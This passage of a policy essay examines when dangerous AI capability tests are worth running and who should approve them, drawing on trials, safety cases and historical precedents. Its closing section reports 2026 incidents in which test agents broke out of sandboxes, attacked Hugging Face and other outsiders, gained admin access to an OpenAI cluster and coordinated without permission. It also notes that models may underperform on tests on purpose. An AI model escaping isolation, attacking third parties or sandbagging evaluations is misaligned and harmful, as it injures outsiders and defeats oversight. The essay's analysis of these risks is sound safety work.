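At a sensitivity of 0.5, a cleared model has the capability with probability 0.10 ÷ 0.86, or nearly 12%. If it were released unprotected, the average loss would be almost 12, so safeguards remain the best choice after either result and the test has no value. It becomes worth running only above a sensitivity of about 0.58. A test that misses many capable models, perhaps because the testers did not elicit their full ability, may be useless for this decision even if it rarely raises a false alarm.

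### What could change the decision

In the example, the developer would add safeguards by default, so only a reliable all-clear can change the decision. If the probability of the capability were only 0.05, the developer would release without safeguards by default, at an expected loss of 5. An alarm could then change the decision, and even the test with a sensitivity of 0.5 would be worth about 1.8. If the probability were above about 35%, the test with a sensitivity of 0.8 would be worth nothing, because a model that passed it would still be too risky to release without safeguards.

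People who disagree about testing often differ on whether danger or safety has to be proven. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, contrasts the researcher Luca Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Under Righetti's assumption, a test is useful if people can trust it when it indicates danger. Miotti and Wasil need a test that people can trust when it indicates safety, which is a harder standard for current tests to meet.

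Whether to test also depends on what safeguards cost. If they cost less than 5 in the example, the developer should add them whatever the result, so there is no reason to test. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, similarly argues that developers can take quick, cheap measures as soon as a risk seems at all plausible. He would have developers make formal commitments, promising certain precautions if a model shows a certain capability, only when those precautions are expensive or take a long time to prepare.

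*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to designing safety tests, recommends starting from the decision that the test will inform. In practice, before the test, a team can write down what it will do after each result. If the team can't name a result that would change its plans, it should cancel the test or find a decision that the test could improve.

The team also has to follow the plan it wrote. Suppose the developer in the example, under deadline pressure, dismisses half of the test's alarms as false and releases those models unprotected. Its expected loss rises to 13, more than the 10 it would have faced without the test.

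### How likely a test is to notice the danger

The developer in the example knows how sensitive its test is, but real developers have to guess. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how the chance of detection depends on the available tests. They place all dangerous capabilities on one scale, in this case from 0 to 10, and estimate an AI system's danger from the highest level that any test detects. Suppose that the threshold for concern is y*, the system's true level is y, and the tests have a constant detection rate of k per level. The chance that they miss the crossing is then

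e^(−k(y − y*)).

A system just past the threshold is easy to miss because few tests lie between the threshold and its true level. As it becomes more capable, more tests could reveal that it has passed the threshold.

In the illustrations, the threshold is 5, and AI systems advance one level per period until they reach 10. The results are for k = 2 (strong tests), k = 0.5 (weak tests) and k = 0.1 (very weak tests).

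| Tests available | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 periods |
| Weak at every level | 8% | 1.5 periods |
| Strong up to level 6, very weak above it | 9% | Just under 0.5 periods |
| Weak up to level 6, very weak above it | 41% | 1.3 periods |

If the threshold is set higher, where the tests are very weak, the chance of missing the crossing is above 80%. Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should split their budget between tests near the current level of AI systems and tests for more severe dangers. If evaluators test only near the current level, their estimate falls further and further behind. They also cannot see the trend towards a distant threshold by testing only near it.

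If we take the sensitivity in the worked example from the formula and keep the other figures the same, the weak tests reach the break-even sensitivity of 0.58 only once a system is about 1.7 levels past the threshold. Until then, a developer who would add safeguards by default should ignore an all-clear from these tests.

The model makes strong assumptions, including that every danger fits on a single scale, that the results of new tests are independent of old ones, and that a test never raises a false alarm. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they did not estimate detection rates for any real tests. An AI system that deliberately underperforms could also make dangers harder to detect at the levels that matter most. The model is therefore better for comparing ways to spend a testing budget than for estimating a particular test's sensitivity.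 It also leaves out accidents during testing, although tests for the most severe dangers are often the riskiest to run.

### Safer ways to get the answer

Passing the 0.4% standard shows only that the dangerous test is better than no test, so the team should also compare it with safer tests. They could use a harmless proxy task, put the agent in a simulation such as a copied network, or run the original test on a weaker model, which is likely to do less damage.

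Sometimes researchers can only run a proxy test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that they can't have an amateur try to build a bioweapon with AI to see whether it is possible. They can check whether a model helps people answer questions about the process. Answering questions is easier than doing the work, so most models that could help with the whole task will pass the test, but so will many that could not. Righetti likewise concludes that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, though one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous.

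An easy proxy therefore tends to have high sensitivity and low specificity. A weaker model has the opposite problem. If it shows the capability, the stronger model almost certainly does too, but if it doesn't, the stronger model still might. The table applies invented but plausible figures to the worked example, including a 0.2% chance of an accident in the full test.

| Option | Sensitivity | Specificity | Value of the result | Expected accident cost | Net value |
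|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test of the new model | 0.80 | 0.95 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Easy, harmless proxy | 0.95 | 0.50 | 3.1 | 0 | 3.1 |
| Simulation | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Full test of a weaker model | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Safeguards without any test | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full test easily meets the original standard, but the proxy is the better choice. Running the full test after the proxy would not be worthwhile either. If the two tests' errors are independent, the full test would add about 0.6 if the proxy had flagged the model and 1.3 if the proxy had cleared it, both less than the expected harm of 2 from an accident.

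The proxy loses this advantage once nearly every new model passes it. In the example, it becomes worthless when its specificity falls below about 0.11. Something like this has happened in biology, where AI models now outperform experts on most standard question sets. Karnofsky suggests preparing for this by designing *limit evals*, the hardest tests anyone could realistically run. His example for biology tests whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon.

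### A biology trial with a harmless virus

The trial that CSIS cited when it discussed physical constraints in biology came close to this design. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the participants worked with a harmless one. Of these participants, 77 were randomly given leading AI models with the safety filters off, as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet.

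Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis combining all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

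So few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If doubled odds counted as the dangerous capability, the trial's sensitivity would be 0.36, which is far too low to justify removing safeguards in the worked example. If only tripled odds counted, its sensitivity would be 0.73, which would be enough.

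Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Two-fifths of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and more experienced users might have learned more from the same models. The researchers also made the work easier than it would be in reality by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and splitting the process into separate tasks. Better models have come out since the trial ended in August 2025.

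The trial was still useful. METR reports in an account of the trial's lessons that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat, and that it showed how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Researchers can use that baseline in later trials of other models. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but because the virus was harmless, the researchers didn't have to weigh these benefits against a possible catastrophe.

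The main practical difficulty was time. Developers typically have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while the trial was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from individual releases, and using them to check the quicker tests. This would work only for releases that a developer can partly reverse, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts. METR also says developers should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones can take months to build.

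### Acting without proof

A developer can also treat a model as dangerous without first proving that it is, which is called *precautionary classification*. On 17 July 2025, while the biology trial was running, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and use a computer. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model met its threshold for "High" capability, which is being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI nevertheless treated the model as High capability and turned on the corresponding safeguards. It did the same with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

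In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the decision as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies need. The biology trial supports OpenAI's choice not to wait, because it was designed to answer almost the same question, took more than a year to prepare and run, and still could not rule out a moderate effect. The low success rate in the AI group does not show that the safeguards were unnecessary, because the trial was too small and ChatGPT agent was not among the models the researchers listed.

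In the worked example, precautionary classification means adopting safeguards, at a cost of 10, without running a test. The developer avoids the risk of an accident, but there is an 80% chance that it didn't need the safeguards. Real safeguards also burden users, for instance when a filter refuses a legitimate scientific question. The benefit of the classification depends on how well the safeguards work. If they removed only half the loss, the expected cost of a release with safeguards would be 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 20, the same as releasing the model without them.

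#### Astra

OpenAI used a similar approach a year later, at an earlier stage of a model's development. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is at this level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. OpenAI based its statement, which it called preliminary, on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

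OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that the company also moved development into isolated environments with restricted network access, and planned tests by government agencies and safety organisations. The drawback of this precaution was that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra was at the Critical level.

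OpenAI took the precaution before releasing ChatGPT agent instead of waiting for conclusive evidence. With Astra, it took the precaution before the more demanding tests, and made them safer by applying the new controls to testing as well as to other work. A team that can't rule out a dangerous capability should prepare its next test as if the model had it, because an accident may otherwise be the first proof that it does.

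Astra's early results already justified safeguards, but further testing could still change decisions. OpenAI might have relaxed some controls if the later results had been weak. Instead, the Critical designation required stronger safeguards during development and before release.

A developer may eventually run out of useful tests. Karnofsky notes that a model could pass the hardest feasible test and still lack the dangerous capability, but that nobody would have a practical way to find out. He suggests that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly. This seems right, since the only remaining test would be the harmful act itself.

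### Making a more dangerous model to decide on a release

Precautionary classification works poorly for an *open-weight* release, in which the developer publishes the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can download and retrain the model, and the developer cannot add safeguards later or recall the model. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models.

Testing the models as they were would have been misleading, because they refused many harmful requests and an attacker could train those refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore trained the larger model as they feared an attacker might, first to stop refusing and then to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars,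 but could not have built such a model from scratch. To estimate the worst case, they used OpenAI's own best training methods.

The retrained model improved substantially in biology but very little in cybersecurity. Overall it remained below o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged below the High level. Both models failed every task in simulated networks unless the researchers gave them hints. The retrained model did somewhat better in biology than other open-weight models, but the team had not retrained those, so the comparison probably exaggerated how much the release would add to what was already available.

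OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the retrained model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI released the original models and kept the retrained versions private.

This is a hard case because the researchers increased the danger in order to measure it. If someone had stolen the retrained model, the test could have caused the harm that it was supposed to prevent. But suppose for a moment that a stolen copy would do no more harm than publishing a dangerous model. Theft then adds to the harm only if the model is dangerous and the test leads the developer to withhold it. If withholding a model costs 10, and the other figures from the worked example stay the same, the test is worth running as long as the chance of theft is below

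4 ÷ (0.16 × 100) = 25%.

If the retrained copy would do ten times as much harm as the published model, perhaps because no attacker could train it as well, the limit falls to about 2%. A developer with good security might reasonably expect to stay within either limit.

OpenAI had good reasons to run this test. The release could not be undone, a safer test could not have answered the question, and a bad result could have stopped the release. The evidence for releasing the models was less conclusive. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was fairly small and their tools simple, and that they may not have reached the model's full ability. The margin in biology was also narrow. In outside tests the retrained model did about as well as o3, and OpenAI had just treated ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family as o3, as High capability as a precaution. An irreversible release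 calls for a wider margin than one the developer can correct.

Wallace and colleagues point out another problem with judging a release only by how much it adds to what is already available. A series of releases might make highly dangerous models public even if each one adds very little. If every release were 5% more capable than the best model before it, on some suitable measure, the tenth would be 63% more capable than the starting point. A developer should therefore also set an absolute limit.

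### When the case for testing holds

Cancelling a dangerous test does not remove the danger if the developer releases the model anyway. Members of the public then run the test themselves, often without knowing it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a release. For example, one system consistently gave bomb-making instructions when users phrased the request in an unusual format, and nobody noticed until the system was public.

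Comparing a test with an untested and unprotected release is fair only if the model would otherwise go out without safeguards. In the worked example, such a release has an expected loss of 20, compared with 6 after a test, so the test would be worth 14 and an accident probability of up to 1.4% would be acceptable instead of 0.4%. An outside evaluator who can't stop the release may face that situation. But the developer can add the safeguards or wait, so it should not justify a risky test by pointing to a reckless release that it can prevent.

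A second argument for testing is that others will soon develop the same capability, so refusing to test only delays the knowledge. If so, an early test gives defenders time to prepare, and a dangerous model or method that the testers create adds less to what others could do. The argument needs evidence that others are close. For gpt-oss, OpenAI looked for such evidence by testing rival open-weight models. On most biology tests, at least one of them scored about as well as gpt-oss did before retraining. Without such a comparison, every developer could justify testing by pointing to the others, and all of them would run tests that none would have run alone.

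Defenders benefit from the test only if they learn the result in time to act on it, so a developer that plans to keep the result secret can't count defenders' preparation as a benefit.

Even when rivals are close, the argument applies only to some kinds of harm. It can excuse creating a model that others will soon have anyway, but not an agent breaking into a hospital's computers during a test. The patients are no better off if another company's agent could have done the same six months later.

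## Who should approve the test

Nobody from the hospital in that example would be present when the developer decided whether to run the test. The team that proposes a test gets the data, the publications and perhaps a product, while people elsewhere bear much of the harm if the test goes wrong. In the earlier worked example, a developer that counted only its own losses would accept ten times the accident risk it should. Team members have often spent months preparing the test, and they wrote the safety argument that someone now has to question.

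A team could in principle correct for all this by counting everyone's losses honestly. Even then it should not decide alone if other teams could run the same test.

### The unilateralist's curse

When several groups can each take an action that affects everyone, the action happens if any one of them thinks it worthwhile. The most optimistic group therefore decides for all of them, and that group has probably overestimated the benefits. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg describe this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

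Suppose that a test would do more harm than good, so that its true value is −1 in some unit, and that five groups could each run it. Each group's estimate has an independent error that follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a group proceeds if its estimate is positive. That happens only if its error is greater than 1, which has probability 0.16. The chance that at least one of the five proceeds is

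1 − (1 − 0.16)⁵ ≈ 0.58.

The test goes ahead more often than not, even though every group means well and judges it correctly 84% of the time. With ten groups, the chance that it goes ahead rises to 82%.

Bostrom and his co-authors argue that a group in this position should not act on its own estimate alone. The groups could share their evidence and form a joint estimate, or defer to a vote or an institution. If they can't communicate, each could require a higher estimate before acting, because it may be the optimistic one. In the example, raising the threshold from zero to 0.83 would reduce the chance that any group proceeds to 16%, the same as for a single group with a threshold of zero. The table shows the results of such rules for this test and for a useful one with a true value of +1.

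| Rule | Harmful test goes ahead | Useful test goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any group may proceed if its estimate is positive | 58% | Almost 100% |
| Any group may proceed if its estimate is above 0.83 | 16% | 98.5% |
| A majority must have positive estimates | 3% | 97% |
| The average of the five estimates must be positive | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Every group has a veto | 0.01% | 42% |

Mutual vetoes almost always block the harmful test, but they also block the useful one 58% of the time, because the most pessimistic group decides. With 20 groups, the useful test would go ahead only 3% of the time. This is a serious objection in medicine or computer defence, where blocking a test can also lead to deaths. Vetoes make most sense when wrongly approving a test would do far more damage than wrongly blocking one.

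The table's figures also hold only if the groups' errors are independent and average out to zero. If all five groups made the same error, a majority vote, an average and a set of vetoes would each approve the harmful test 16% of the time. If the groups instead share a bias, with each overestimating the value by 0.5 because it expects credit for the result, the chance that at least one proceeds rises from 58% to 84%, and the chance that a majority approves from 3% to 17%. An approver who gains nothing from the test is therefore a better choice than a committee of laboratories that expect credit for it.

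A team rarely knows how many others have considered the same test, but it can ask whether anyone able to run it has declined to, and why.

### Asilomar, 1975

Molecular biologists tried to make a decision of this kind jointly in the 1970s. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments, and researchers largely complied. The following February about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the experiments.

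They had very little evidence about the danger, so they sorted experiments into rough classes rather than calculating a risk, and matched the containment to the class, from minimal to high. For riskier experiments they wanted stronger physical barriers and host bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They agreed not to do some experiments because no available containment seemed adequate. This approach gives an approver a useful alternative to a plain yes or no, because better containment may make an otherwise unacceptable experiment acceptable.

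The conference could only make recommendations. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned them into guidelines in 1976, and institutions that broke the guidelines could lose their federal funding. Companies that used their own money were not bound by them. NIH relaxed the guidelines over the following years, as research continued without the harm people had feared.

Asilomar does not prove that scientists can regulate themselves, though people often cite it as proof. The dangers turned out to be small, so lax rules might have worked just as well. Most of the people who made the decisions also wanted the research to resume, and they set aside the question of deliberate misuse. The best evidence in their favour is that they stopped work before anything had gone wrong and gave up some experiments altogether.

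### Gain-of-function research

In the H5N1 dispute, the main argument about approval began after the experiments had produced dangerous viruses. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had each made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. NIH had helped fund both teams. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals withhold details of the methods. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. The board could not forbid publication, and because the viruses already existed, it could influence only who learned the methods.

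Flu researchers agreed to a voluntary pause in January 2012, which lasted about a year. The US government later used its control of research funds to move the decision earlier. In October 2014 it stopped funding certain gain-of-function work on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted this funding pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a review process for proposed research that could create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. Only a handful of projects received this review in its first years, partly because the agency that wanted to fund a project also decided whether to refer it.

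The government published a broader policy in May 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before that date, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it within 120 days. The order ended federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and suspended it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. Officials missed the deadline. By then the rules had changed four times in eleven years, so researchers planning such work have to check which version applies before relying on an earlier approval.

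A funder can refuse before the work starts, which the Asilomar scientists and the biosecurity board could not do. But a laboratory with private money does not need the grant. The 2025 order asked officials for a separate plan to cover privately funded research. This gap would be much larger in AI, where companies pay for most of the leading tests themselves.

### What a court could ask

A court can stop an experiment regardless of who funds it, but judges cannot easily assess advanced science. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) proposes a way for them to review a risk such as that of the Large Hadron Collider without settling the physics. Johnson, a law professor, also wrote *The Black Hole Case*.

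Judges have often relied on experts to supply probabilities and costs. In 1997 a US court considered such figures before refusing to stop the launch of Cassini, a space probe carrying 32.8 kilograms of plutonium. Johnson argues that this method works poorly for CERN's collider. About half the world's particle physicists went to CERN for their research, and all five members of its safety group worked in its theory division. Calculating the risk also required knowledge that the collider was meant to provide, such as whether space has hidden dimensions.

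CERN's chief scientific officer told a reporter that officials were under instructions to call the probability of disaster zero instead of very small. That made it harder for critics to ask how small a risk would be acceptable, as they had about the earlier collider at Brookhaven.

Johnson suggests that a judge should examine the people making an argument and the form it takes, for example whether their careers depend on the answer, whether their organisation welcomes dissent, and how many of their steps required discretion. He points out that bias cannot make anyone believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but it can influence a long argument. After theorists undermined one of CERN's reasons for thinking that black holes posed no danger, physicists offered another, and the conclusion stayed the same. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on a safety report, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion",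 although he also said that the public had a right to expect CERN to show that its arguments were valid.

A judge could also compare how scientists view their own risks with how they view other people's. The physicist Lisa Randall wrote that financial experts had ignored unlikely events and might have conflicts of interest. But she trusted physicists' judgement that the collider was safe, and admitted she did not quite know how to reconcile the two views.

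The answers to these questions can be a reason to trust a safety argument less, but they can't establish that an experiment is dangerous. Most ambitious projects have interested experts and a complicated safety argument, so a judge who treated those features as enough to stop a project would stop nearly all of them. A changed argument is ambiguous too, because honest scientists revise their reasons as they learn. Johnson's method doesn't specify how much doubt should justify stopping an experiment.

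Courts also hear cases only from people with *standing*, the legal right to bring them. In 2010 a US appeals court dismissed a lawsuit over the collider because the plaintiff had not shown a credible threat of harm to himself. Outsiders may be unable to show such a threat when the experimenters have most of the knowledge. An AI test would be even harder for them to challenge because it may be secret and over in a day.

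Johnson's questions are still useful to other approvers. A company director who can't judge a model's hacking ability can find out who wrote the safety argument, what they gain if the test runs, and whether they would accept the same argument from a competitor.

### How developers approve AI tests

AI companies mostly approve their own tests. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares the bodies that three of them use for serious risks. Google DeepMind refers plans to internal councils, and OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reports to its leaders and a board committee. Anthropic can refer cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company.

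A company can use this power against its own interests, as OpenAI did when it paused work on Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was also keeping its largest planned training run on hold, and that it assessed each paused job before letting it resume. But OpenAI took these measures after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and it alone decided when each job was safe to restart.

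Outside evaluators can offer a second opinion, but they cannot refuse approval. AISI tests leading models but does not approve or ban them (Eastern Eye, *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI*). It gets early access under voluntary agreements, and the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). By 12 October, AISI had resumed testing leading models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). An evaluator that can lose access this way has little leverage over a developer. AISI also runs dangerous tests of its own, including the one in July that reached real people, so evaluators need an independent approver too.

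#### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. The operator of a British nuclear plant writes the case, and a regulator with legal powers decides whether it is good enough.

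*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper defines development as designing and training a system and applying its safeguards, and deployment as releasing it to users or giving it real tasks. A capability test of an unreleased model fits neither definition neatly, though it may expose outsiders to harm. Anyone who asks for safety cases therefore needs to mention tests explicitly.

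OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. Several senior managers would review the documentation, and each could veto the run. They would include a head of research or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

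If three such reviewers made independent errors like those of the five groups above, they would approve the harmful test only 0.4% of the time and the useful one 60% of the time. But the reviewers work for the same company and read the same documents, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. Their vetoes also can't stop another company from running the test. Holding managers accountable for the safety case may help more, because it gives the people who want to run the test a personal reason to look for problems.

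By November OpenAI had begun using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. It adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. An outsider can't tell from this wording whether a particular high-risk test would have to go to either body.

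Feakins and his co-authors warn of "paper safety", in which people fill in a safety case like a form to justify a decision already made. They criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on release, after developers have made the important choices. By comparison, they say, engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. OpenAI's proposal partly answers this criticism because it applies during training. Feakins and his co-authors also fault one published example for attaching evidence directly to a claim without an argument to connect them. A team makes the same mistake if it offers a low hacking score as proof that an agent will stay inside its sandbox, and the approver should ask for the missing reasoning.

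Some researchers propose that reviewers read a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. This resembles the opposing team that Ord and his colleagues suggested for colliders. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including Britain's Ministry of Defence have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the method was originally meant to replace safety cases. Their objection is weaker when reviewers would read both cases. If all the experts work for the developer, paying some of them to argue against the test may be the only way to get an informed opposing view.

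#### Voluntary practice and law

The US government's guidance of 16 October 2026, from NIST, NSA and CISA, covers tests. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies recommend that an organisation's senior leaders accept the level of risk before any training run, evaluation or deployment begins or resumes, and that independent auditors assess the organisation's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that leaders should have a structured risk assessment before they decide, and that one assessment can cover several runs.

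If a named leader signs off on the test, the organisation will find it harder to claim later that nobody knew about a risk. But these leaders usually want the result as much as the team does, and the recommendation that they sign off doesn't define how much risk they should accept. An assessment shared across several runs can also become outdated between them, so it needs an expiry date.

The guidance is voluntary, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* confirms. But the National Law Review article, written by lawyers, predicts that it will become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. If courts use it that way, a developer that skipped the assessment could find a negligence claim harder to defend against. That would encourage caution before a test, but it would not give anyone outside the company the power to refuse one.

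Existing AI laws cover internal tests only partly. Neither California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act nor the EU's AI Act requires a developer to get government permission before an internal capability test. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes what these laws require from its own practices that go further. The processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets these laws, apply to models it has released, and to internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. British ministers plan legal amendments on reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but those would apply after an incident.

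The table compares what each kind of approver can do.

| Approver | Evidence | Power to refuse | Basis of that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar conference | Expert judgement, with few data | Could only ask colleagues to hold back | Voluntary, until NIH tied funding to its guidelines |
| US funder of pathogen research | Research proposal and risk review | Can withhold money | Government policy; weak over private research |
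| Court | Evidence from both sides | Can order a halt | Law, if someone with standing sues in time |
| AI company's leaders | The company's own risk assessment or safety case | Can stop any of the company's tests | Company policy |
| Outside AI evaluator | Its own tests of the model | None over the developer's tests | Voluntary access agreement |

### People outside the test

Whether outsiders should have a say depends partly on whether the testers can identify them beforehand. If an agent will deliberately contact a real company's systems, the testers should get that company's permission. Security firms already do this before they probe a client's network, since breaking in without consent is normally a crime. It makes no difference to the owner whether a person or a model chose the steps.

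Testers can't ask everyone an escaped agent might reach for permission. Giving each of those people a veto would also block almost every test, as the example with 20 groups suggests. The people at risk need a representative who has no stake in the result and can refuse the test.

In 1976, the year after Asilomar, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned that Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The council held up the riskier experiments for several months and appointed a review board of local residents who did not work in the field. After hearing scientists on both sides, the board recommended allowing the research with somewhat stricter precautions than NIH required, and the city made those precautions law in 1977. This is only one case, but it is evidence against the assumption that lay people will forbid whatever they don't understand.

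Medical research provides a more permanent model. Under US federal rules, a board that reviews studies on human subjects must include at least one person from outside the institution and one whose main concerns are not scientific. The institution's leaders may stop a study the board approved, but they may not approve one it rejected. AI developers could adopt the same arrangement for their most dangerous tests, so that leaders could still refuse a test but would need independent approval to run one. The board would need a wider remit than a medical board, which mainly protects participants and is instructed to disregard the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained.

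Members of such a board could read plans that the public can't see. They would need enough time and technical help to question those plans, and fixed terms, so that a developer could not replace them after they refused a test. A board that served several developers would also learn when one proposed a test that another had declined to run.

Outsiders also need to know promptly when a test has harmed them. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga complains that the US guidance is written for AI developers and neglects the organisations their agents break into. He reports that OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. His firm has a commercial interest in potential victims' defences, and the agencies do recommend notifying affected parties, including those who were not the final target. But he is right that those parties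 cannot enforce a voluntary recommendation. Before the test, an approver could require the developer to commit to a deadline for notifying anyone affected and to paying for the damage. The developer would then have to count some of the outsiders' losses as its own when deciding whether to run the test.

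## AI tests in 2026 that went beyond their designers' expectations

In 2026, agents in cybersecurity tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI attacked people and organisations that had no part in the tests. All three testers had reduced the models' safeguards. OpenAI relied on isolation instead, but its agents broke through it. Anthropic also relied on isolation, but a configuration mistake meant its agents were never isolated. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and relied on them not to misuse it.

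### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI wanted to measure the full cyber ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model that it never meant to release. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. University researchers published ExploitGym in May 2026. The best model in their paper solved 157 tasks, or 17%, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). Together, OpenAI's models had found correct answers to 700 of the tasks at least once, but never to the other 198. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible.

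According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet connection and no permitted way to contact the others. The agents got software packages from an internal service that could reach the internet, so their isolation depended on the assumption that they could use the service only to install software. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report. But OpenAI was not using the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, although it already used them on many training runs.

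The agents were on the internet by 8 July. Between 10 and 13 July they used other people's credentials to get into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an account at another organisation and an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

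*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, for METR and Redwood Research) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other without permission and that about 700 of these had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched took no part.

#### Two months of warning signs

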